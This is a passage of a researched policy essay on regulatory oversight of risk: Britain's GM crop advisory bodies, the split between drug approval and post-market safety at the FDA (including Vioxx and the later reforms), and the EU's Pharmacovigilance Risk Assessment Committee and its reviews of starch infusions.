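Supporters of engineered crops reply that these disputes are about paperwork and farm income, because the food has done almost no demonstrated harm. The evidence on harm is good. The British government's answer to MPs, in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Advanced genetic techniques for crop improvement* (2015), cites the European science academies' finding of "no validated evidence" that genetic modification does more harm to health or the environment than other plant breeding. StarLink, the most prominent American scare, led to 28 suspected cases, none of them confirmed.

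The reply is strongest against the fear that the technique is dangerous in itself. It is weaker on small or slow effects, which would be hard to detect without monitoring. In 1999 Britain's chief medical officer and chief scientific adviser found no evidence of inherent harm, but still suggested a national unit to monitor the population for effects. The reply also does not address resistant weeds, which harm farmers without making consumers ill.

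### Britain's expert committees

Britain divided the work by type of question as well as by product. In 1976 it set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group to examine laboratories' proposals, assess the hazards and advise on precautions, as the education secretary told Parliament (Hansard 1976). Its job was close to the NIH committee's, but it reserved four places for nominees of the Trades Union Congress, the national federation of unions. Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation* records that three of these nominees signed a declaration of confidentiality so they could discuss proposals that laboratories wanted kept secret. In 1984 the government replaced the group with a committee under the Health and Safety Commission, the workplace regulator. The new committee advised mainly on safety at work.

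The Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment, which an act of 1990 gave a statutory basis, advised ministers on releases outside the laboratory. Its scientists assessed each release individually. Another committee assessed food safety until that work moved to the European Food Safety Authority in 2004.

The British committee considered how herbicide-tolerant crops affect the plants around them, a question American agencies had largely passed over. Between 1999 and 2003 the government ran trials on working farms that compared such crops with ordinary ones. There was less wildlife in and around fields of engineered beet and oilseed rape than around ordinary ones, and more around engineered maize (Walgate, *Mixed results in GM crop trial*). In January 2004 the committee advised that growing the beet and rape as in the trials would harm farmland weeds, on which other wildlife depends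 (Times Higher Education, *UK government advisors identify adverse environmental effects in GM crop trial*, 2004). The government did not let the beet and rape go ahead but approved the maize with conditions. In March Bayer, which owned the maize, gave up on selling it in Britain.

The trials measured effects on wildlife and did not test whether weeds would become resistant. The committee's remit also excluded conventionally bred crops, even though a herbicide-tolerant crop from ordinary breeding encourages the same spraying. Its chair, Rosie Hails, agreed with an MP that it was illogical to examine an engineered crop and ignore a conventionally bred one with the same trait (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *GM foods and application of the precautionary principle in Europe*, 2015).

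### A commission for the longer view

By 1999 engineered food had become a political crisis in Britain. The Cabinet Office minister told Parliament that a government review had kept the case-by-case committees but found a need for bodies that would take "a broader long-term view" (Hansard (1999)). The Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission began work in June 2000 under Malcolm Grant, a Cambridge professor of land economy. Its remit included ethics and public acceptability. Environmentalists had complained that too many members of the existing committee had close links with industry. The new commission's members ranged from opponents of engineered crops to employees of biotechnology companies.

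The Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission could only advise the government. Its September 2001 report, *Crops on Trial*, argued that the farm trials could not settle whether to allow commercial growing, because ethical, strategic and economic questions mattered too (Farmers Weekly's *Farm-scale GM trials not enough* (2001)). It also advised the government to hold a public debate. Ministers agreed in July 2002, and the debate, called *GM Nation?*, reported in 2003. The Open University describes the debate as rushed and says it found general unease and little support for early commercial growing.

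The government found the commission's next major report harder to accept. It recommended wide gaps between engineered and ordinary crops, and state-backed compensation for farmers whose harvest picked up engineered genes. The government said industry should pay, and industry refused.

The commission clearly widened the argument, but it is hard to credit it with any decision about a particular crop. The beet and rape failed on evidence from farm trials that had begun before the commission existed. It had most effect on process, as with the public debate, and on making ministers answer the question of who pays for contamination.

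### Why the commission closed

In December 2004 an independent reviewer, Neil Williams, recommended winding up the commission by the end of the financial year (Hansard (2004)). Brown (2004) wrote in the Guardian's *Minister to abolish GM scrutiny body* that the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, wanted to be rid of a body that had repeatedly obstructed plans for engineered crops. Elliot Morley, a junior minister, denied this and said that the commission had done excellent work and had reached the end of its programme (Farmers Weekly's *GM commission to be abolished*). Williams had described the commission's relations with Beckett's department as "strained", though its relations with other sponsors were good. Members had at times excluded the department's officials from meetings. The commission closed at the end of April 2005.

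The official account is incomplete, because Williams had also recommended replacing the commission with a similar body that had a wider remit, and the government carried out only the closure. That is easier to explain if the government wanted to be free of the commission's advice than if the commission had finished its work. Demand for the commission had also faded by then, since nobody was about to plant an engineered crop in Britain. The commission was easy to close because it had no statutory basis and one of its sponsoring departments was hostile to it. The committee on releases continued because ministers needed it to comply with European law.

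In 2015 MPs called for a permanent citizens' council on the social and ethical effects of new crops. The government declined, saying it was happy to have a general debate but did not want a formal mechanism for weighing such matters in regulatory decisions. It added that nobody seemed ever to have used the European procedure for referring ethical questions to a committee.

Guy Poppy, chief scientific adviser to Britain's food regulator, told the same MPs that most European safety assessments since 2004 had been favourable, yet member states had never produced a majority vote for approval. He put this down largely to politics. Governments had no recognised place to raise wider concerns about who benefits or who loses out, so they seem to have expressed them through votes that were supposed to be about safety.

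## Drug approval and later drug safety at the US Food and Drug Administration

Unlike engineered food, nearly every medicine that works injures some of the people who take it. The FDA approves a drug when it judges that the known benefits outweigh the known risks, then monitors it for unknown risks. Before 2007, one office decided both whether to approve a drug and whether to restrict it later, while a much smaller office studied the injuries and gave advice.

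### Why trials miss rare and delayed harms

Suppose a harm strikes one patient in 10,000, and a company tests its drug on 3,000 people. Each of them has a 0.9999 chance of escaping the harm, so the chance that all of them escape is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 74 percent. That leaves a 26 percent chance that the trial shows even one case. The company would need about 30,000 patients to raise that chance to 95 percent. Once a million people take the drug, the cases are certain to appear:

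| True risk | Chance that a trial of 3,000 shows at least one case | Expected cases among 1 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 percent | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26 percent | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 percent | 10 |

Delayed harms are even harder to detect. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006), FDA generally recommended testing on 1,500 people for drugs intended for long-term treatment of non-life-threatening conditions, but only 100 of them had to take the drug for a full year. If a harm affects one patient in 1,000 and appears only after a year's use, there is less than a 10 percent chance that any of those 100 people would experience it. Trial volunteers also tend to be healthier than the eventual patients, who may have several illnesses and take several medicines.

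A drug's harm can also be hard to detect when the drug raises the risk of a common illness. Suppose that one in 100 arthritis patients has a heart attack each year, and that a painkiller raises the risk by half. In a one-year trial with 1,500 people on the painkiller and 1,500 on something else, researchers would expect about 22 heart attacks in the first group and 15 in the second. Two groups taking identical pills would differ by at least that much about one time in six. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the harm, the trial would need roughly 7,700 people in each group. Yet if a million patients took the painkiller for a year, it would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks.

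FDA's main tool after approval, its database of injury reports, has the same weakness. Companies must report serious and unexpected injuries within 15 days, and doctors and patients may report them too. This works well for liver failure, which is rare enough to make a doctor suspect a drug, but people seldom connect a 70-year-old's heart attack to the arthritis pills the patient was taking.

### The office that decided and the office that advised

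Both offices belonged to FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research. In the 2005 fiscal year they compared as follows:

| | Office of New Drugs | Office of Drug Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 715 | 106 |
| Spending | $110.6 million | $26.9 million |
| Share of spending paid by company fees | $57.2 million | $7.6 million |
| Evidence it mostly used | Clinical trials | Injury reports and health records |
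| Role once a drug was on sale | Decided what to do | Advised |

The Office of New Drugs employed mainly physicians and other scientists who specialised in particular diseases. The Office of Drug Safety employed pharmacists, who read injury reports, and epidemiologists, who studied how often an injury occurred among everyone taking a drug. Its surveillance division had 47 staff, and FDA received more than 400,000 reports a year. The division wrote about 600 analyses in 2004. The Office of New Drugs had requested 71 percent of them, and the division's staff had started 7 percent on their own initiative, a share that had been falling. The Office of Drug Safety and its predecessors had eight directors in ten years.

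Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a forerunner of the pesticide fee law, drug companies paid FDA fees to hire more reviewers, and FDA promised to decide most applications within set times. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* (2007) reports that the median review time for a priority drug, one that might offer a real advance, fell from 16.3 months in 1993 to about half that by 1995. FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval until Congress renewed the law in 2002, and even then the fees covered only drugs approved after 2002, for two or three years each.

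Approval work seems to have crowded out the study of drugs already on sale. As with pesticides, applicants pressed for decisions on their products, while there was no similar pressure for studies after approval. Reviewers did pay attention to harm, however. FDA estimated that the Office of New Drugs spent 51 percent of its working time on safety, before or after approval.

FDA also had little power over approved drugs. It could withdraw an approval but rarely did, and manufacturers themselves removed all ten drugs that left the market for safety reasons between 2000 and early 2006. FDA had no explicit power to order a new warning and could require safety studies only in a few situations, so otherwise it had to negotiate. Companies completed only 24 percent of the post-approval studies they had agreed to between 1991 and 2003.

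### Vioxx, from approval to withdrawal

FDA approved Vioxx, Merck's arthritis painkiller, in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. Older anti-inflammatory drugs can cause ulcers and stomach bleeding, and doctors hoped Vioxx would not. Laboratory work had suggested that it might cause heart attacks by affecting blood platelets, so FDA searched Merck's data on about 5,000 patients for signs of this. The agency's reviewer concluded that only a larger database could settle the question, according to the hearing record in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005).

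Merck soon had a larger database from its VIGOR trial, which gave about 8,000 people either a high dose of Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen, to find out whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach. The Vioxx group had five times as many heart attacks. Merck argued that naproxen must protect the heart. Two outside specialists told the senators that this could not explain the result, because even aspirin prevents only about 20 to 35 percent of heart attacks. If naproxen prevented 35 percent and Vioxx had no effect on the heart, the Vioxx group would have had about one and a half times as many heart attacks as the naproxen group. To explain a fivefold difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent.

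Merck gave FDA the results in June 2000. FDA's outside advisers discussed them in February 2001, and the label changed in April 2002, 22 months after the results arrived. The new text appeared under "Precautions" rather than the more serious "Warnings". Sandra Kweder, the acting director of the Office of New Drugs, conceded that such changes normally take several months at most, but said that FDA had been collecting more data.

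The FDA had some reason to doubt that the danger extended to ordinary doses. Most patients took 12.5 or 25 milligrams a day, and the VIGOR trial had used 50. Two trials in elderly patients showed no more heart trouble with Vioxx than with a placebo, and very few heart problems occurred in a trial of about 6,000 arthritis patients at a lower dose. But that trial lasted only three months, so it was a poor test for a harm that may build up slowly. In 2001 the Office of Drug Safety examined the injury reports and found them inconclusive, because arthritis patients are often old and have many heart attacks anyway.

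FDA itself then funded some of the research on this question. David Graham, an epidemiologist and the Office of Drug Safety's associate director for science, studied the records of 1.39 million patients with the health insurer Kaiser Permanente. Of these patients, 26,748 had taken Vioxx and 40,405 had taken its competitor Celebrex, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. The study, which took nearly three years, found that high doses of Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death 3.7 times compared with Celebrex, and low doses 1.5 times.

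On September 30, 2004, Merck withdrew Vioxx, which some two million people were then taking. Another company trial, APPROVe, had compared 25 milligrams of the drug with a placebo to see whether it prevented growths in the colon. After 18 months, patients taking Vioxx had more heart attacks and strokes than those taking the placebo. Merck had started VIGOR to support a claim about stomach safety and APPROVe to test a new use, though Kweder credited FDA's vigilance for both trials. FDA could encourage such studies but had no general power to require one on heart risks.

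### Graham's testimony and the size of the harm

Graham testified to senators seven weeks after Merck withdrew Vioxx. *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* (Graham, 2004) describes a conference poster he prepared that August, which advised against prescribing the drug at high doses. The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested changing that conclusion because FDA was not considering such a warning. Graham said that managers in the Office of Drug Safety had threatened to block the presentation, and that one of them had called the study "a scientific rumor" eight days before the withdrawal. Kweder replied that disagreement is part of science and pointed out that Graham had presented the poster on August 24.

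Graham estimated from the Kaiser study that there had been nearly 28,000 excess heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Using the risks from Merck's own trials, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000, and he thought that 30 to 40 percent of those patients had probably died. The Los Angeles Times (2004) calculated that this meant 26,000 to 55,600 deaths.

Kweder objected that these were the output of a model with several assumptions, "not real deaths". She also argued that death rates in the two arms of VIGOR had been equal, and that a fair account would include the bleeding ulcers Vioxx had prevented. The point about ulcers is a good one, since Graham's figures cover only the heart. The equal death rates are less reassuring, because a trial that followed 8,000 people for an average of eight months would include few deaths of any kind. The higher estimate also depends on the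 assumption that patients outside the trials faced the same relative risks as those inside them.

The lower estimate, by contrast, is probably too low, because it compares Vioxx with Celebrex rather than with no drug. In February 2005 FDA's advisers agreed unanimously that Celebrex also raises the risk of heart attack. The true figure is uncertain by a factor of several, but even 28,000 cases would be an enormous harm that no individual doctor was likely to notice.

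Graham blamed the agency's structure. The office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, and acting meant admitting that the approval might have been a mistake. Graham also objected to the standard of proof. Before approving a drug, FDA normally wants evidence strong enough that chance would produce it less than 5 percent of the time if the drug did not work. This test protects patients from useless drugs, but using it for side effects can leave a harmful drug on the market, because a harm counts as unproven until the evidence is very strong.

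Graham illustrated this with a pistol that has 100 chambers and 90 bullets, which he suggested FDA would call unloaded. The comparison is statistically wrong, because a result at the 90 percent level does not mean that a drug has a 90 percent chance of being dangerous. His underlying complaint still holds. Waiting for proof makes sense when the delay would do little harm, which is not the case when two million people are taking a drug.

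### Four drugs under GAO's microscope

In March 2006, GAO published a review of FDA's handling of four other drugs. It chose them to illustrate how FDA made decisions, did not judge the science, and warned against generalising from them.

Bextra, a painkiller similar to Vioxx, could cause severe skin reactions. The Office of Drug Safety analysed the problem six times between 2002 and 2004. In March 2004 its staff asked for a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, because the reported risk was 8 to 13 times higher than for similar drugs. The Office of New Drugs at first disagreed and asked for a further comparison, but accepted the warning about five months later. Pfizer withdrew Bextra in April 2005 at the FDA's request.

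Propulsid, a heartburn drug, could disturb the heart's rhythm. FDA and the manufacturer strengthened its warnings several times from 1995, and in 1998 the company wrote to 800,000 health professionals. A later study found that the 1998 warning had not significantly reduced the share of Propulsid patients who should never have received it. Some staff in both offices had wanted to move towards withdrawal before then, but Propulsid stayed on sale until 2000.

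In 2002 staff in the Office of Drug Safety recommended withdrawing Arava, an arthritis drug linked to liver failure. The responsible director in the Office of New Drugs answered that making recommendations was not their job, and in March 2003 the director's division kept their analysis out of a meeting of outside experts. However, managers in both offices also disagreed with the analysis, partly because they doubted that Arava had caused some of the liver failures. Arava stayed on sale with stronger warnings. A more powerful safety office might have removed a drug that many patients needed.

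GAO's fourth case was Baycol, a cholesterol drug that could destroy muscle and that its maker withdrew in 2001. GAO also described a similar episode over antidepressants. In February 2004 FDA stopped one of its epidemiologists from presenting an analysis that linked the drugs to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children. Managers considered the analysis too preliminary and asked outside experts to reclassify the cases. The new analysis supported the epidemiologist's finding, and FDA asked for boxed warnings in October. The directors of the drug centre and the Office of New Drugs later told GAO that keeping the epidemiologist from presenting had been a mistake.

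Staff said the two offices usually agreed. When they disagreed, FDA had no criteria for deciding what evidence justified which action. Some safety staff described their reports as falling into a "black hole", and the Office of Drug Safety could not tell GAO which actions its staff had recommended in 2004 because it kept no record. GAO urged FDA to track safety issues until they were resolved, and asked Congress to consider letting FDA require more studies.

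The FDA had already created a Drug Safety Oversight Board in 2005 to settle disputes. The board advised the director of the drug centre, and eleven of its voting members came from the centre, including three from each of the two offices. By February 2006 it had handled no formal disputes.

### The Institute of Medicine and the separate safety centre

After Vioxx, Senator Charles Grassley, medical journal editors and consumer groups wanted to take post-market safety away from the office that approved drugs. Some proposed an independent centre within FDA, and others a separate agency. Either would have turned FDA's internal split between approval and safety into something close to outside monitoring. Graham said that as early as the late 1970s an expert panel had recommended a separate safety operation with full powers.

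Supporters of an independent drug safety office compared it to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that regulates flying. The board can publish its findings and recommend changes, but it cannot ground an aircraft. The comparison therefore supports a safety office that nobody can silence, but not the decision-making power that supporters also wanted.

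Opponents argued that no one can judge a drug's risks apart from its benefits. A centre responsible only for injuries would have little reason to consider patients who do well on a drug, and would need its own physicians to do so properly. Approval and safety monitoring rely on much of the same evidence, so two centres would have to review it twice. Europe later kept both jobs within one agency but gave safety its own committee. Asked directly, Kweder told the senators that an independent office was worth looking at carefully.

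Vioxx is mixed evidence for separating drug safety from drug approval. An independent centre could have published Graham's study without asking the Office of New Drugs. But managers in the Office of Drug Safety also resisted the study, that office's own 2001 analysis was inconclusive, and no office had the legal power to make Merck run a trial on heart attacks.

FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine to study the problem, and the institute's committee reported in September 2006. Committee members visited the drug centre and spoke confidentially with more than 30 current staff. The Institute of Medicine's *A Culture of Safety* (2007), the chapter on the agency's working habits, describes "a troubling relationship" between the two offices and finds that the fee goals had severely skewed the centre towards reviewing applications. FDA had to report to Congress each year on how fast it reviewed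 applications, but had no similar duty to report on how it monitored drugs after approval. In a survey by the health department's inspector general, 40 percent of staff with at least five years at FDA said that reviews had become worse at allowing thorough, science-based work.

The committee proposed that the offices share authority over safety decisions after approval, with a member of the safety office joining the review team for each new drug. It discussed separating the offices but did not recommend it. It wanted safety goals in the fee law, a fresh review of each new drug's evidence within five years, and a special symbol on the labels of new drugs for their first two years. It also wanted a six-year term for the FDA's commissioner and much more public money.

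### What the 2007 law changed

Congress renewed the fees again in September 2007, through the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. It left the offices where they were but gave FDA powers that neither had possessed:

- FDA can require a company to run studies or trials of an approved drug when there is evidence of a serious risk, but only after concluding that injury reports and electronic surveillance would not be enough.
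- FDA can order changes to a label. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why none is needed, and FDA can impose its own text if talks fail.
- FDA can require a risk management plan, known as a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy. The plan might limit a drug to certified pharmacies, or oblige patients to have blood tests before each prescription.
- FDA had to build a surveillance system covering the health records of 100 million people by July 2012.

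The law backed these powers with fines and let FDA spend fees on the safety of any approved drug, whatever its age. It also added $225 million in drug safety fees over five years, a large increase relative to the programme's $32.5 million budget for the 2006 fiscal year.

The surveillance system, called Sentinel, addresses the weakness that Vioxx exposed. FDA writes a question, such as whether people starting one drug have more heart attacks than people starting another. Insurers and health systems answer it from their own records and return summary results without sharing patients' files. FDA met the target of 100 million people and opened the full system in 2016. Sentinel can count common illnesses that doctors would never report as side effects, but differences between patients can still look like effects of the drug. It also depends on someone first suspecting a problem.

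In 2009 the two offices signed an agreement promising each an equal voice on significant safety problems. The Office of Drug Safety, by then renamed the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, had also gained staff. The agreement was a weaker form of the institute's remedy, because an agreement between managers is easier to ignore or undo than a law.

### What later auditors found

Auditors confirmed that FDA used its new powers, but it was often unclear whether they worked. In 2013 the health department's inspector general reported on 49 risk management plans for which FDA had reviewed companies' assessments. FDA judged that only seven of the plans had met all their goals. Nearly half of the assessments left out information FDA had asked for, and the agency had no reliable way to measure whether a plan reduced injuries.

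A December 2015 GAO report found that FDA's records of safety issues and required studies were incomplete, out of date or inaccurate, and that staff could not easily use them for oversight. GAO had made a similar complaint almost ten years earlier. FDA had the necessary powers by 2015, so a lack of powers cannot explain the problem. No applicant was pressing FDA to track safety issues and studies.

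Injuries still come to light after approval, as the calculation predicts. Downing and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2017 that, of 222 new drugs FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, nearly a third later had a safety withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a public safety notice, typically about four years after approval. Those figures do not show that the approvals were mistakes, because a working surveillance system should produce warnings.

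### Did the fee deadlines lead to worse approvals?

Counting withdrawals is a poor way to tell whether the fees made approvals less safe. Withdrawals are so rare that their rate varies widely. GAO found that 4.39 percent of new drugs were withdrawn in 1985 to 1988, 1.56 percent in 1993 to 1996 and 5.34 percent in 1997 to 2000, with only 15 withdrawals in the whole period. Kweder preferred a long-run rate, which the agency put at a steady 2.7 percent. Neither rate can separate the effect of the deadlines from the effects of everything else that changed.

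In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues published a better test in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The FDA had promised to decide 90 percent of applications within six months for priority drugs and, after 1997, within ten months for others. If reviewers were rushing to meet these deadlines, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline should later have had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times.

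FDA's staff found errors in the data, and Carpenter acknowledged them, admitting that the team had missed four or five boxed warnings. Carpenter added that FDA's own records had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005:

| | Approved just before a deadline | Approved at other times |
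|---|---|---|
| Number of drugs, corrected data | 88 | 226 |
| Later withdrawn or given a boxed warning, original data | 14 percent | 3 percent |
| Later withdrawn or given a boxed warning, corrected data | 15 percent | 5 percent |

In the corrected figures, about 13 of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had later safety problems, compared with about 11 of the 226 others. At the lower rate, about four of the 88 would have had problems. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large, although reclassifying a handful of drugs could still shrink it noticeably. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not yet had a chance to review the revised analysis.

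The harder objection is that reviewers may approve a plainly safe drug early and argue about a doubtful one until the last week, in which case the deadline isn't what causes the later safety problems. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tried to address this by using a longer series of drugs and comparing approval times before and after the deadlines existed. They found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines and that these approvals again had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records of FDA advisory meetings suggested that this may have happened because staff ran short of time at the end of a review, when they settle the label's wording and the plan for managing risks.

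This makes a real effect of deadlines more likely but does not rule out the objection, since drugs were not assigned to deadlines at random. Downing's team also found more safety problems among drugs approved near a deadline, but fewer among drugs that FDA approved within 200 days, which suggests that the easy cases do go through first. Speed itself seems less dangerous than a deadline that forces a decision before the review is finished.

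FDA and the industry later changed the schedule. Since late 2012, the ten-month clock for most genuinely new drugs has started 60 days after the application arrives, which gives reviewers about a year in total.

### Staff cuts and policy changes in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration laid off nearly 20 percent of FDA's workforce in 2025, according to the fact-checking site Crosscheck in *Did Trump Cut Funding to the FDA?* (2026), but Congress blocked most of a proposed $400 million budget cut. In *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, Bilodeau (2026) reported in November that FDA was rebuilding its drug divisions after layoffs and early retirements, and that companies were finding the agency harder to deal with.

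It is too early to measure the effect on patients. A side effect that FDA staff missed in 2025 might not become visible for years, and the published totals do not separate the safety office from the rest of the agency. But if managers must choose which vacancies to fill first, surveillance is again the easier work to postpone, even though the 2007 law gave it its own funding.

At the same time, policy moved towards faster approval. In June 2025 the commissioner, Marty Makary, announced vouchers that promised selected companies a decision in one or two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. Downing's results show that a very short review is not necessarily a bad one, but they came from drugs that turned out to be easy to review, while the vouchers promise a fast decision whether the drug is easy or not. In August 2025 the FDA also began publishing injury reports daily, which helps outside researchers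 look for patterns but does not add staff to investigate them.

Makary resigned in May 2026. *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, had reversed some of Makary's policies and that a senior Democrat wanted an investigation into the effects of the cuts. In November the White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner, Heidi Overton (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*). Diamantas's resignation took effect on December 4, and HHS named Sara Brenner as his replacement (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

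FDA is refilling its drug divisions under its second acting commissioner in seven months. The 2006 committee had wanted commissioners to serve a fixed six-year term to avoid such turnover. The current drug fee law expires in September 2027, and Congress could use its renewal to set deadlines for safety work that are as firm as those for approvals.

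## The European committee for drug safety

After the Vioxx withdrawal, American critics asked for a drug safety centre separate from the office that approves medicines, but Congress declined to create one. The European Union partly separated the two functions. One committee of its regulator, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), recommends whether to approve a medicine. Since July 2012, another, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, has concentrated on safety (pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for side effects). The safety committee has its own members and votes on its own recommendations, but other bodies make the final decisions.

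### Benfluorex and the law of 2010

The French company Servier began selling benfluorex in France in 1976 under the name Mediator. It was licensed for diabetes and high blood fat levels, but doctors also widely prescribed it as an appetite suppressant, according to Prescrire, a French drug bulletin. It can damage the heart valves and the lungs. Concerns about the drug began in 1998, and there were warnings about heart valves in Spain by 2003, yet it stayed on sale in France, its biggest market, until 2009. In June 2010 the lung specialist Irène Frachon published a book about the damage, and Servier sued and forced the removal of its subtitle, "How many deaths?". In October the newspaper Le Figaro reported an official estimate of 500 to 1,000 deaths. By 2012 the range had widened to between 500 and 2,000, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Public Health Committee backs EU-wide withdrawal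 of dangerous medicines* (2012).

The committee was planned before the scandal, so the scandal can't explain its creation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the committee in December 2008, and the European Parliament approved the final text in September 2010, a few weeks before Le Figaro's report. The vote was 559 to 7, according to the legislative record in Parltrack's *2008/0257(COD) Medicinal products for human use*.

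Parliament and the national governments gave the committee more authority than the Commission had intended. The Commission's draft, reproduced in a report by the European Parliament (2010), called it an "Advisory Committee" that should "support" the approval committee. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1235/2010* (2010), required the approval committee to "rely on" the safety committee's assessments but kept it responsible for the final opinion on risks and benefits. Members of Parliament's health committee had wanted to allow departures from the safety committee's recommendations only on "strong scientific and public health grounds". Under the compromise, a body that departs from a recommendation has to explain its scientific reasons.

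Mediator had more influence on a second round of changes in 2012. The drug had been sold in six countries under national licences, and a warning in one did not oblige the others to act. Pink Sheet's *Improved EU Pharmacovigilance May Not Prevent Another Mediator* argued that the 2010 law still had loopholes of this kind. Under the amended law, a country considering whether to suspend a medicine for safety reasons must tell the others and start an EU-wide review. A company that stops selling a medicine must state whether safety is the reason.

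### From a signal to a decision

The process starts with a signal, which is information suggesting a new link between a medicine and an injury, or a new aspect of a known link. Staff at EMA and the national agencies look for signals in EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects. One committee member, or one country's agency if the medicine has only national licences, then confirms that the signal deserves attention. The committee decides how urgent it is and may ask the manufacturer for more data. As *Signal management and risk minimization strategy* describes, the committee can then recommend no action, further study, or a regulatory change such as a new warning in the leaflet.

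A more serious concern leads to a formal review. EMA announces the review, and companies, health professionals and patients may send evidence. In an urgent review, the committee has 60 days to make its recommendation, which can go as far as suspending the medicine's licence. A country that cannot wait may suspend the medicine within its own borders.

If any of the products under review has an EU-wide licence, the safety committee's recommendation goes to the approval committee. If they all have national licences, it goes to a coordination group that represents the member states. Either body has 30 days to respond. If the coordination group is unanimous, the member states carry out its decision themselves. If it is divided, or if the approval committee gave the opinion, the Commission makes a decision that binds every member state.

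Officially, this takes 90 days plus the Commission's time, whereas the FDA took 22 months to change the Vioxx label after receiving Merck's trial results. The comparison makes Europe look somewhat faster than it is, because the 90 days start only when somebody opens a review.

### Who sits on the committee

Each of the 27 EU countries names one member of the committee. The Commission picks six independent scientists and one member each to represent patients and health professionals, according to EMA's *Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee Rules of Procedure* (2021). Iceland and Norway also send members, but they and the chair cannot vote. That makes 35 votes when every seat is filled, and a recommendation needs 18 of them, however many members attend. If no proposal wins a majority in a safety review, the existing rules stand and the medicine stays on sale.

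When the EU created the committee, the approval committee had no seats for patients or health professionals. The approval committee judges whether a medicine works well enough to justify its risks. The safety committee must also take the benefits into account, but it mainly finds, measures and reduces the risks. It advises on a new medicine's risk management plan before approval, so the people who will monitor the medicine have some say at the start. This resembles the Institute of Medicine's proposal to put safety staff on the FDA's review teams.

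Members who disagree with a recommendation must give their reasons in writing, and EMA publishes those reasons with the members' names. FDA's safety office, by contrast, once kept no record of its staff's recommendations.

The two committees are less separate than this suggests. EMA's *PRAC members* lists all but two of the 27 national members as working for their country's medicines agency or health ministry. The same agencies license medicines at home, so a member may have to criticise their own employer's decision, though members from other countries had no part in it.

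### Three attempts to suspend starch infusions

Hydroxyethyl starch is a solution that doctors drip into a vein to replace lost blood volume. Its large molecules are supposed to stay in the bloodstream longer than those of a salt solution, the usual alternative. Hospitals had used it for decades when large trials, most published in 2012, found that it increased the risk of death in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the risk of needing dialysis in critically ill patients.

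| Date | Safety committee | Coordination group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Suspend | No vote | Manufacturers asked for a re-examination |
| October 2013 | Suspend, in the re-examination; restrict, in a parallel review | Restrict | Commission ordered restrictions in December |
| January 2018 | Suspend | Suspend | Commission asked both to reconsider |
| May and June 2018 | Suspend | Keep, in accredited hospitals only | Commission agreed in July |
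| February 2022 | Suspend | Suspend | Commission suspended the licences in May |

In 2013 the committee re-examined its recommendation to suspend starch solutions. Its rules allow a re-examination to use only the evidence available the first time, and on that evidence it again favoured suspension. Some countries had meanwhile acted on their own, which obliged the EU to open a second review that could consider new studies. *Starch Wars* reports that different groups of experts worked on the two reviews, and that evidence of short-term improvements in circulation and lower blood loss influenced the second. The two reviews reached opposite conclusions on the same day, October 10. The committee adopted the milder one itself rather than being overruled, and EMA's *Hydroxyethyl starch solutions for infusion* presents that decision as a response to the new evidence. Doctors could still use starch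 for sudden blood loss when salt solutions alone were not enough, but not for patients who had sepsis or burns or were critically ill.

Many doctors ignored the limits. Two studies that became available in 2017 found that between 69 and 77.5 percent of use was outside the rules. In January 2018 the committee again recommended suspension and the coordination group agreed by a majority. The Commission then asked whether a suspension would leave some patients without a treatment they needed, and whether tighter controls might work instead. The committee still recommended suspension, but according to EMA's *Hydroxyethyl starch solutions* (2018), the coordination group changed its position, citing the role of starch in some countries' medical practice. The group believed that supplying only accredited hospitals with trained staff would keep starch away from patients at risk.

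Doctors were divided too. Laake, Tønnessen and colleagues (2018) backed the suspension on behalf of the Scandinavian anaesthetists' society in *The SSAI fully supports the suspension of hydroxyethyl‐starch solutions*. *Even normal saline is harmful if used wrongly*, a 2018 opinion article in The BMJ, argued that the recommendation misread the evidence because every fluid can harm if doctors give the wrong amount or give it to the wrong patient. Doshi (2018), in *EMA recommendation on hydroxyethyl starch solutions obscured controversy*, reported that scientists whom EMA had asked for independent advice complained that it had ignored them. Almashat of the campaign group Public Citizen thought the recommendation came "nearly five years too late".

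### The study that settled the dispute

To test whether the 2018 compromise worked, the two manufacturers had to pay for a study of how hospitals used starch under the new controls. The study covered 1,851 patients in 32 accredited hospitals between May 2019 and September 2020. The results are in EMA's *PRAC non-interventional imposed PASS final study report assessment report* (2022).

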